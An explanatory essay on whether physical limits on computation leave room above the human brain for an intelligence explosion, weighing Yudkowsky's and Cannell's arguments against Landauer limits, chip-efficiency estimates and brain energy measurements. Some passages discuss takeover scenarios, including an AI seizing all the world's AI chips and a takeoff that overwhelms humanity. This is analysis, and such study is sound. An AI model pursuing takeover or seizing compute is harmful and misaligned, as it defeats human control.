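# How far physical law lets minds improve on the human brain, and how much improvement an intelligence explosion needs

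## The question and the argument that depends on it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, at an increasing pace. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. How far it could go depends partly on how much the starting AI can be improved. Most versions of the argument start with an AI about as capable as a person, which is why the human brain matters in this debate. If a brain does a millionth of the computing that physics allows for the same energy, an AI that starts at human level has a lot of room to improve, but if brains already work near the limit, it has little, at least on that measure.

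Headroom is how many times better a system could do on a stated measure before reaching the limit set by physics or by a stated technology. Writers on the subject usually count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million.

### From Good to "foom"

The idea goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess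 what principles the machines would devise for their successors.

Good gave no numbers. He gave a reason for the process to start, but he did not argue that enough improvements were possible beyond the human level to leave people "far behind."

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph and recast it as a question about what rate of return a mind gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He is also the best-known proponent of the fastest version of an intelligence explosion, a hard takeoff or "foom", in which an AI goes from about human level to far beyond it in hours, days or weeks.

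### The half-a-million claim

The number that started the argument about brains comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a December 2021 essay in which Yudkowsky attacked a way of forecasting AI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had used the brain's computation, among other biological quantities, to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She gave it an even chance by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky objected that brains and AIs will use computation so differently that the comparison is useless. He wrote that one might as well predict the arrival of AI from the brain's power consumption of 20 watts.

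As part of that case, he argued that a general intelligence could in principle be much more computationally efficient than a brain. One of his two reasons was serial speed. A chip can perform about a billion operations in sequence each second and a neuron about a hundred, so some jobs that take an immense amount of computation with neurons should take little on a chip.

His other reason was that evolution leaves recent and complicated organs badly optimised. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, may be close to 100 per cent efficient in thermodynamic terms, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Neurons are younger and messier. Each stretch of nerve fibre has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane before it can fire another fast pulse. The result, on Yudkowsky's figures, is that the brain computes about half a million times less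 efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature allows. (The usual yardstick here is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must release.)

Half a million is 5.7 orders of magnitude, which most people in the debate round up to six. Yudkowsky was vaguer about software. He wrote that the brain's software would not be 100 per cent efficient compared with the theoretical maximum, nor 10 per cent, nor 1 per cent. Taken literally, this leaves room for a software gain of more than a hundredfold, which multiplied by half a million gives more than fifty million. Yudkowsky did not do that multiplication, and nobody has shown that the two gains are independent.

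In the essay, he uses the figure to support a claim about how poorly evolution optimises, and hence about how much computation a machine as clever as a person would need. He did not write that a self-improving AI would improve by the whole factor, or how soon it might. It is still natural to link the figure to a runaway process, since elsewhere in the essay he imagines AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and spend thousands of subjective years working on new computing technology.

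By 2025 the emphasis had moved to speed and copying. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year, and in its online supplement, under the heading *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they still hold that human brains are nowhere near the limits of physical possibility. But their argument there is that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine on existing hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person. It would not sleep, and it could copy itself and trade experiences with the copies. They add that being far better on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, and cite the Spanish conquistadors as an example.

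Energy also comes up in the supplement's answer to *won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?* People use data and power much more efficiently than present AIs, with a whole human body running on about 100 watts, and Yudkowsky and Soares take this as proof that AI can become far more efficient. This is consistent with the 2021 claim, which compared the brain with physical limits rather than with present AI. Almost nobody disputes that present AI has room to improve before it is as efficient as a brain, but people disagree about how much improvement is possible beyond that.

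### Cannell's reply

Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in neural networks and graphics processors, argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that there is little such room. If the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the practical limits on energy efficiency, hardware should keep improving by about that much after AI has matched the brain. That is perhaps two decades of Moore's law (the long-running exponential improvement in chips) at the pace of the time, and an intelligence explosion could compress it into much less time. If the brain is already near those limits, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match it, which leaves little for a hard takeoff. Cannell thinks the evidence favours an efficient brain.

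A year later he extended the conditional to software. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, quoted the half-a-million passage in full and wrote that if the brain's hardware and its software are both efficient, there is "little to no room for recursive self improvement". A follow-up within days, Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, spelled out the accounting. The intelligence of a system, he wrote, is limited by the smaller of two products:

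- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules available
- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per dollar × dollars available

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. "Intelligence per FLOP" measures software efficiency, "FLOP per joule" and "FLOP per dollar" measure hardware efficiency, and the number of joules and dollars used measures scale. An intelligence explosion needs some combination of these to increase quickly by many orders of magnitude.

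Written this way, the argument has a gap. A near-optimal brain limits what software and hardware efficiency can contribute, but it doesn't limit how much energy or money goes into an AI, so Cannell makes a separate argument about scale. In April 2023 he estimated that the world had under a million high-end AI chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. An AI that seized all of them would get about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a week. He estimated that training a human-level system takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and assumed that each further level of capability takes ten times as much computation as the last. At the high end of that range, a week of all the world's chips is not enough for a single step above human level. At the low end, it is enough for two steps and about half of the computation for a third (Cannell writes "perhaps 3"). As he said himself, the calculation dates quickly because the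 supply of computation grows every year.

A second gap is that the conditional assumes an AI would match the brain's abilities and its efficiency at the same time. An AI could equal a person at research while drawing a thousand times the power. Its efficiency could then improve a thousandfold before it matched the brain's, however close the brain is to the limit.

The dispute is partly about what the half-a-million figure means. Yudkowsky may have meant that somebody could build a machine as capable as a brain that used about a millionth of the energy, without being much larger, slower or less reliable. That would put the brain a long way from the Pareto frontier, the set of designs in which no quality can improve unless another gets worse. Or he may have meant only that the brain is that far from the limit for reversible computers, hypothetical machines that compute without erasing information.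 Cannell thinks the Pareto claim is wrong. He accepts the claim about reversible computers, though he expects such machines to be very large, fragile or exotic, and says that if this was all Yudkowsky meant, they agree. Others thought Cannell had switched standards himself. In a reply titled *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil objects that Cannell starts from thermodynamic limits but ends up relying on practical engineering constraints, which future inventors might overcome.

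### The premises

The argument for a sudden and overwhelming takeoff comes to four premises. Headroom above the brain bears on them very unequally.

1. *The human brain is far below the limits, in hardware, in software or in both.* This is the headroom question itself.
2. *An early AI, at about human level, can reach a large part of the available gain quickly.* Headroom hardly touches this. A high ceiling does not say how long the climb takes, and new chips take months or years to design and manufacture whatever physics allows.
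3. *Each gain speeds the next, so that the process accelerates.* Headroom touches this in part. It caps how many rounds of improvement there can be, and gains probably get harder to find near the cap. It does not fix how much one gain helps with the next.
4. *The result overwhelms humanity.* Headroom touches this only if overwhelming humanity takes a very large gain in efficiency. Whether the AI would want to do it is a separate matter, on which headroom has no bearing at all.

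So even if the brain is a million times below the limit, an explosion might not follow, because the second and third premises could still be false. People disagree more about whether refuting the first premise would rule one out.

The commenter habryka, replying under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, said it would not, because efficiency gains are one of many ways to make AIs much smarter than people, and an AI whose hardware was no better than a brain's could still build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell accepts that AI will surpass people. He expects AIs to run much faster than human minds by using enormous resources, calls a fast foom "possible but unlikely", and thinks that if AI ends humanity, it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting it in the economy. His argument is aimed at a takeoff that happens in days on existing hardware, and it has some force there. The brain's efficiency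 matters much less for a takeoff over several years, with new factories and power stations.

Another commenter, under Cannell's follow-up, objected that humans far surpassed the other animals. If animal brains were already efficient, then an efficient brain is evidently no barrier to the appearance of something much more capable. Cannell's post had already answered that human brains are scaled-up primate brains, trained for longer, and that what changed was language, which let brains pool what they had learned. He thinks this transition can happen only once. He may be right, but on his account the largest jump in capability on record came with no great change in the efficiency of the hardware, and the claim that nothing comparable can happen again doesn't follow from any measurement of neurons.

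Cannell also says that most of the uncertainty about very rapid improvement lies in software. He thinks a sudden large gain there is unlikely because, he argues, evolution explored the design space for hundreds of millions of years and human researchers then arrived at the same solutions. This argument is much looser than one based on the heat released by erasing a bit.

### A thousand times what?

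People on both sides talk of minds that are many orders of magnitude more intelligent than ours, but intelligence has no agreed unit. "A thousand times longer" has a definite meaning because lengths add, so a thousand metre rules laid end to end make a kilometre. Intelligence doesn't add in this way. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, so a score of 200 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 100. Cannell proposes defining the power of an intelligence as the mutual information between the actions open to an agent now and the states of the world it could observe later. This is roughly a count, in bits, of how much the agent's choices determine about the future. It is a legitimate quantity, but it is very hard to measure for a person or a company.

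A commenter on the same post tried to work out what "thirty times John von Neumann" would mean, referring to the mathematician often cited as an example of extreme ability. It might mean that one AI does as well as thirty von Neumanns, that a hundred such AIs do as well as three thousand, or that adding the AI to a team of a thousand scientists helps as much as adding thirty von Neumanns. These tests would not necessarily give the same result, since thirty people rarely get thirty times as much done as one.

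Five narrower quantities can be measured, and one can improve without the others. Energy per operation is the joules spent on each step of computation. Speed is how long a system takes to finish a given task. Size is how much computing fits in a given volume. Data efficiency is how many examples a system needs to reach a given skill. Cannell estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens (word fragments) in a lifetime, and that the language model GPT-3 trained on about fifty times as much. Task performance is how well the system does the job, which is what people worried about a takeoff care about.

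Some of these trade off directly against each other. By the figures in *Brain Efficiency*, a machine equivalent to the brain that used the same energy per operation would draw about 10 watts at the brain's top rate of a thousand cycles a second. At a billion cycles a second, it would be a million times faster but draw about 10 megawatts, because each operation would still use as much energy as before.

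A program can outperform people at a task without needing less experience to learn it or becoming more capable in other fields. Yudkowsky often cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. It learned far faster than any human player in calendar time and became much stronger. But Cannell points out that it trained on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips and played far more games than an expert could play in a lifetime, so it showed no advantage over a person in the number of games needed to reach a given strength. Its skill at Go also did not make it any better at chemistry.

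Cannell's explanation is that Go is a tiny world that a small, fast network can capture completely, so most of a human brain is wasted on it. He expects the machine's advantage to disappear on tasks as complicated as the real world. A commenter objected that AI has also beaten the best people at the video game Dota 2, which is far more complicated than Go.

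## Physical theory: the limits on computation and how far chips are from them

Physics limits three of those five quantities: how little energy an operation can use, how fast it can happen, and how much memory fits into a given space. The energy limit gets most of the attention because Yudkowsky's half-a-million figure is a ratio of energy use to that limit.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer has to release heat whenever it destroys information. The argument uses the entropy of a system, S = k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states the system could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit could be in either of two states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Erasing the bit means setting the cell to a fixed value, say 0, whatever it held before. The cell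 then has only one possible state, so its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero.

The cell has lost k ln 2 of entropy. The second law of thermodynamics says total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which at temperature T means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, and at room temperature (300 kelvin) it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

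Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains the same result by tracking where the information goes. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. The computer can move it to another memory cell, but then it hasn't been erased from the computer. Otherwise it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat, and nobody can get it back.

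Ordinary logic destroys information too. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Three of the four possible inputs give a 0, so nobody can tell from a 0 what went in. If all four inputs are equally likely and the gate discards them, it loses an average of about 1.2 bits per operation.

The simple formula applies when a bit has two possible states, both are equally likely, and the surroundings are at a single temperature. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute listed these conditions in an interview, published as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). The general rule for a single temperature is that the least energy needed is kT multiplied by the drop in entropy. A bit that is already known to be 0 in 99 cases out of 100 has little entropy, so erasing it takes only about 8 per cent of the usual minimum energy.

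### A glass bead as a one-bit memory

Nobody tested the limit directly for half a century. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, tested it with a glass bead two micrometres across in water. A focused laser can hold such a bead in place. They switched the focus rapidly between two nearby points to make two wells with an energy barrier between them. The bead stood for 0 in the left well and 1 in the right. With the barrier at 8kT, the bead would stay in one well for about 3,000 seconds on average before thermal motion carried it across.

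To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier to 2.2kT over one second. Then they moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead towards the right-hand well, and raised the barrier again. The bead was supposed to finish on the right wherever it had started. They recorded its path with a fast camera and used the path to calculate the heat released, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles.

When they pushed slowly, the average heat levelled off at kT ln 2. Some single runs fell below this limit because random collisions with water molecules helped the bead along, but the average did not. At best, the bead ended up in the intended well about 95 per cent of the time, and an erasure that sometimes fails has a lower minimum heat because some of the information survives. At a success rate of 50 per cent, nothing is erased and the minimum is zero.

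Faster erasure released more heat. For long pushes, the excess over the limit was inversely proportional to the push's duration, so only an infinitely slow erasure would release exactly kT ln 2. The slowest erasures took tens of seconds, while a processor runs through more than a billion cycles per second. Transistors are far smaller and faster than the bead, so its numbers don't carry over to them, but the trade-off between speed and heat does.

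A dependable memory also needs more energy. In the bead experiment, each additional kT of barrier multiplies the expected time before an accidental flip by about 2.7. By the same formula, a barrier of kT ln 2 would have held the bead for about two seconds. A chip with billions of transistors needs a far higher barrier to run for years. An ordinary chip dissipates most of the energy it puts into the barrier.

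### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Other limits would apply even to a computer that released no heat. The Margolus–Levitin theorem in quantum mechanics shows that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore do at most 2E/πħ operations per second, however its designers divide the energy among its parts.

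Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed similar limits based on the minimum energy needed to communicate a bit, though Lloyd notes that critics accused him of misinterpreting the energy-time uncertainty relation. Under Jacob Bekenstein's bound, the entropy inside a region, and so the number of bits it can store, cannot exceed a fixed multiple of its radius times the energy it contains.

Lloyd worked out the physical limits of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its total energy, mc², is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. He estimated its maximum memory as the largest entropy a kilogram could have in a litre, about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Even if each FLOP counts as tens of thousands of logical operations, the H100 is more than 30 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's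 limit on speed.

This limit is not a realistic measure of how much chips can improve. To use all its energy, the computer would have to convert all its matter to energy, and its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to correct its errors and get rid of the heat this produces. With one error in ten billion operations, it would need to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

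Lloyd also considered a less extreme case, in which each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter stores one bit. That gives about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, but getting data in and out is still a problem. At 10¹² bits per second, reading even 10²³ bits in sequence would take thousands of years. The bounds are also not settled. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* uses gravity to derive limits that are a thousand times tighter than Lloyd's for parallel computing and a billion times tighter for serial computing. Even a billionfold correction makes no difference to chip designers, which suggests that these bounds do little to constrain anything people might build.

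### From erasures to arithmetic

The Landauer limit is much closer to real machines, but it is a limit per erasure, and AI chips do arithmetic. Comparing them takes an exchange rate. The research group Forethought worked one out in March 2025, in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which it describes as a rough research note:

1. At room temperature, one joule pays for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.
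2. An arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and outputs one, so it loses 8 bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more. Forethought rounds the total to 10.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.
4. Chips at the time managed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so the ceiling was about three million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The figure for existing chips is the least doubtful part. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the H100 at 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for 16-bit numbers. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu expect the energy an operation ideally needs to grow with the square of the number of bits, which would put the H100 at about 5.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for 8-bit numbers. That is within a factor of two of Forethought's figure.

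Using a 2026 figure instead changes the answer only slightly. In June 2026, IBM announced a chip technology below one nanometre and said it could reach the market within about five years. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that it is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than IBM's 2-nanometre chip of 2021. If Forethought's chip improved by the full 70 per cent, the gap would shrink from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 6.2.

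The number of erasures per FLOP matters a lot more. Ten is right only for a multiplier that erases almost nothing except its inputs, and real multipliers erase much more. Ho and colleagues started from a published design for multiplying 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch each cycle, so they took 30 switches per FLOP as the minimum. For the maximum, they added control logic and assumed that most of the transistors switch, which gave 3,000. Each switch in an ordinary chip discards stored charge, so it can reasonably be counted as at least one erasure. By the square rule, an 8-bit operation needs four times as many, between 120 and 12,000.

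| Erasures per 8-bit FLOP | Ceiling, FLOP per joule | Gap from 10¹³ FLOP per joule | Gap if the chip were 70% more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Forethought) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 orders of magnitude | 6.2 |
| 120 (from the lowest count of Ho and colleagues) | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 12,000 (from their highest count) | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The same chip is 3.4 to 6.5 orders of magnitude from the limit, depending on how many erasures we assume a multiplication needs. The lower two rows apply to circuits like today's. Somebody may find a way to multiply with fewer erasures, so the first row is the better guess at what physics allows an irreversible machine.

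Differences in counting probably also explain why published estimates of the gap disagree so much. Bérut and colleagues wrote in 2012 that silicon circuits dissipated about a thousand times the Landauer limit per logic operation, and cited predictions that they would reach the limit within a couple of decades. In 2020 Wolpert put silicon computers seven or eight orders of magnitude above the limit. A single logic operation is a much smaller unit than a useful calculation, which also has to move data.

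### Epoch's 200-fold estimate

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) technology, which represents bits by electric charge and discards the charge as it computes. Ho and colleagues studied how far this kind of chip could improve. They considered the energy used to switch transistors, the energy used to charge the wires between them, and the energy lost to leakage, the small current that gets through a transistor even when it is off.

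The estimate of switching energy starts with the Landauer limit and adds one or two orders of magnitude for reliability. With some allowance for other published estimates, the range is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, or roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. Multiplying this by the 30 to 3,000 switches in a 4-bit FLOP gives the energy the FLOP uses to switch transistors.

Wires can cost more than transistors. By the paper's figures for chips of the time, a 16-bit FLOP took about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while sending a single bit across a chip took 600 and fetching one from main memory about 5,000. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its capacitance per unit of length, its length and the square of the voltage:

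- Capacitance has hardly changed in decades. The industry's own reports put it at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in 2007 and again in 2022, and Ho and colleagues allow at most a tenfold improvement.
- Length should fall as transistors shrink. From about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, they allow for anything between 190 and 12.5.
- Voltage is about 0.7 volts now. In theory a transistor could still switch at 0.036 volts, but the current when it was on would be at most about four times the current when it was off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably eat up the savings. They settle on 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Going all the way down to 0.1 would by itself cut the energy for wires about fiftyfold.

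Leakage turned out to be small enough to ignore, although in the early 2000s industry forecasters expected it to dominate power use by the end of the decade. Chipmakers then adopted a new transistor shape, the FinFET, which leaks far less. Changes in design like this can greatly shift a limit based on current engineering. At the leakage rates of older transistors, a chip with as many of them as an H100 would lose about 520 watts, compared with about a hundredth of a watt with FinFETs.

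Ho and colleagues then ran a simulation that drew each quantity at random from its range and added up the energy, over and over. The typical result (the geometric mean) was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule. By the square rule this is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. (The paper's table gives 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule as the best case for wires, where its own inputs multiply out to ten times that. Since the simulation draws on the inputs, the slip should not affect the result.)

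The range within one standard deviation of the estimate is wide, from about 40-fold to about 1,000-fold. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it had for graphics processors, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years from 2023.

This estimate is compatible with Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses both, the smaller for current technology and the larger for whatever might replace it. When both are calculated for 8-bit operations, the two ceilings are 4.4 orders of magnitude apart. About 2.1 of those come from the larger number of switches per operation, 1.7 from the extra energy that makes each switch reliable, and 0.6 from the wires. Unlike the Landauer limit, none of these three is a law of nature. But a working irreversible computer will need some of each, so its real ceiling is presumably somewhere between the two.

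Some of the paper's assumptions favour chips. To get an upper bound, it considers mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, although a working chip also has to fetch data from memory. *The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 essay by Sarah Constantin in *Asterisk* magazine, noted that peak arithmetic speed had risen 90,000-fold in 20 years, while the rate at which main memory delivers data had risen 30-fold. On the other hand, the paper's definition of CMOS leaves out analogue circuits, optical connections, processors that compute inside their memory, and reversible logic, all of which might do better.

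### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit by never merging two states into one. The usual building block is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate again restores the original bits, so it erases no information. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Other fixed inputs give NOT and copying, and these three operations are enough to build any digital computation.

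Every AND leaves its two inputs behind, so the memory fills up, and erasing it would release the heat that the design was meant to avoid. In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way to restore the memory without erasing anything. The computer runs the program, copies out the answer and then runs the whole program backwards. Works in Progress compares this to a hiker retracing their steps. The method takes about twice as many computing steps, and enough memory to hold the leftover inputs in the meantime.

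Wolpert doesn't think reversible computing works for a computer that someone wants to use more than once. In his view, the owner must eventually erase everything stored during the computation, as well as the old input to make room for a new one, which "wipes out any energy savings." He says contemporary statistical physicists regard the approach as a non-starter. But according to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, reversible computing is a way around the limits and will soon be the only one left for general digital computing.

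Bennett's method seems to answer part of Wolpert's objection. Running the program backwards clears the intermediate results, so only the input and the copied answer remain to be erased. A program that takes a million steps for every bit of input or output should therefore erase very little compared with an ordinary computer. The objection is much stronger for short calculations on a constant stream of new data. Noise will also sometimes flip a bit, and Lloyd points out that a machine must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy for each error it corrects.

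Wolpert also points out that a computer that uses only logically reversible operations can still waste energy, because reversible logic removes only one source of heat. The main remaining source in today's chips is the way they move charge. An ordinary circuit stores a 1 as charge on a tiny capacitor. Charging the capacitor from a fixed voltage V wastes ½CV² in the wiring, where C is the capacitance, and draining it to ground wastes another ½CV². If the supply voltage rises gradually instead, the charging loss falls to roughly CV² × RC/t, where R is the resistance and t is the time the rise takes. When the voltage falls again, the charge can flow back into the supply. Engineers call this adiabatic switching.

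By this formula, taking twice as long halves the loss. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a software tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible adiabatic ones, likewise describes a roughly one-for-one trade of speed for energy. The charge can return only if the circuit un-computes the value the charge represents, which takes extra signal lines and steps and leaves some unwanted outputs.

Running chips more slowly saves energy but takes more chips to do the same work. Halving the clock rate halves both the energy lost per operation and the number of operations per second, so the power falls to a quarter. Two slow chips can then do the work of one fast chip with half the power. A thousandfold saving would require a thousand times as many chips, each running at a thousandth of the speed, and leakage would cancel some of the saving because it continues however slowly a chip runs. Slowing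 chips down is therefore poorly suited to a hard takeoff on existing chips.

### Test chips in 2025 and 2026

The best-known attempt to build such a machine comes from Vaire, a start-up in London. Michael Frank, who works there, was drawn to AI as a student in the 1990s but turned to the physical limits of computing when he realised how much energy AI would need (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Vaire said initial tests suggested its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but nobody outside the company had verified this when *Fortune* reported it in May 2025 (Kahn, 2025).

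Vaire's test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that passes energy back and forth like a pendulum. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in a test in August 2025, it drew about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist gives "energy-recovery factors" of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adding circuit, at 500 million cycles per second. If the factor is a ratio of energies, 1.41 means a saving of 29 per cent, which is consistent with the Science News figure.

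A factor of 1.41 is 0.15 orders of magnitude. Vaire put most of its effort into the power supply, so this isn't a fair measure of what the approach can do. Vaire's co-founder, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised and would concentrate on it in a second chip. Erik DeBenedictis, an engineer who runs his own computing company, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" than anyone before to a useful reversible chip, but still had a challenge ahead. A year later, *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026), in the German technology magazine t3n, still described the component as promising and said that further demonstrators must follow.

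A group in Edinburgh saved more energy at a much lower speed. In *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025), Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues describe a chip they made with 16 artificial neurons, which identifies which of four directions an arrow points in an image of 8 by 8 pixels. It was right more than 95 per cent of the time. Its neurons used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than a simulated conventional equivalent. The chip recovers charge but doesn't use reversible logic. It runs at only a million cycles per second, on a very old 130-nanometre process, and its connections are fixed at manufacture.

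Comparisons of this kind can overstate the advantage of adiabatic logic. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) assumes, for both technologies, that every gate is active in every cycle, and acknowledges that the gain would be smaller in practice. Ordinary gates use little energy when they aren't switching, and Ho and colleagues use a figure of only about a tenth for the share that switch at a time. If adiabatic gates use energy in every cycle even when idle, a tenfold advantage under the paper's assumption would disappear.

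Superconducting circuits, which work only at very low temperatures, do better. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) models, but does not build, a circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy each cycle, cutting energy use thirtyfold. In October 2026, Amir reported in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* on a superconducting memory bit that takes an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip and has a claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips, not counting the energy used for refrigeration.

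The energy needed for refrigeration cancels the advantage of running the bit cold. The bit works at −269 °C, or about 4 kelvin, where the Landauer limit is about 72 times lower than at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator needs about 71 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to a warm room, which brings the total to 72 joules. Real refrigerators need more. If Amir's factor of five refers to the limit at the bit's own temperature, the whole system uses at least five times the room-temperature limit. Five times the limit would still be far better than any ordinary chip, but this is only one memory bit, and a processor also needs logic and wiring.

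### What a ceiling leaves open

The Landauer limit would bind a superintelligent chip designer as much as a human one. No irreversible computer at room temperature can erase 10²¹ bits with one joule. An argument for a takeoff that relies on chips becoming ten orders of magnitude more efficient must therefore also rely on reversible computing. Vaire's reversible test chip cut energy use by only about 30 per cent.

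Chips are still far below the physical limit, but the limit doesn't determine how much of the gap anyone can close, or when. Getting from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule would take more than 21 doublings, and at least some of them would need technologies that nobody has yet turned into a working processor. IBM's 70 per cent gain is less than one doubling, and the company expects to need up to five years to bring it to market.

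The energy an operation uses also doesn't determine how much intelligence it produces. GPT-3 would give the same answers on a chip a million times more efficient, using a millionth of the electricity. Whether the saved electricity could run a much more intelligent system depends on the software. Wolpert notes that the ribosome, which only assembles proteins in living cells, gets within about two orders of magnitude of the limit, far closer than AI chips are by his estimate for silicon.

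## Measurements of the brain set against the limits

To compare a brain with the physical limits, we need to know how much power it uses and how much computing it does with that power. Physiologists know the power to within about a factor of two. The amount of computing depends on what counts as a computation, which is much of what Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree about.

### The brain's energy budget

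Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, puts the human brain's power at 10 to 20 watts. Sharna Jamadar, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and her colleagues reviewed studies that tracked glucose use and blood flow in the brain. They concluded that demanding tasks take only about 5 per cent more energy than rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* For a brain that uses 20 watts at rest, the increase is about one watt. This increase understates the energy that thinking uses, because a resting brain is already regulating the body, planning and daydreaming. At least half of the brain's energy keeps neurons ready to fire by maintaining the voltage across their membranes.

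The cortex uses most of its signalling energy to send signals from place to place. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy used to move signals from the energy used to combine them inside a neuron. A preprint of the study, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts long-distance communication at 3.5 watts and computation at 0.1 watts. Both figures count only energy delivered as ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. The split is uncertain, as a first version, Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at a little over 20 times as much. On the later figures, eliminating the energy used for computation would save only about 3 per cent of the combined total, so any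 large saving has to come from communication.

Levy and Calvert also compared the 0.1 watts with the physical minimum and found that a neuron computes 10⁸ times fewer bits per joule than the physical limit allows. Their first preprint estimated more than 7 bits per second per neuron, and the cortex has about 20 billion neurons, so 0.1 watts is about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit. That is roughly 2 × 10⁸ times the Landauer limit, close to the factor they found.

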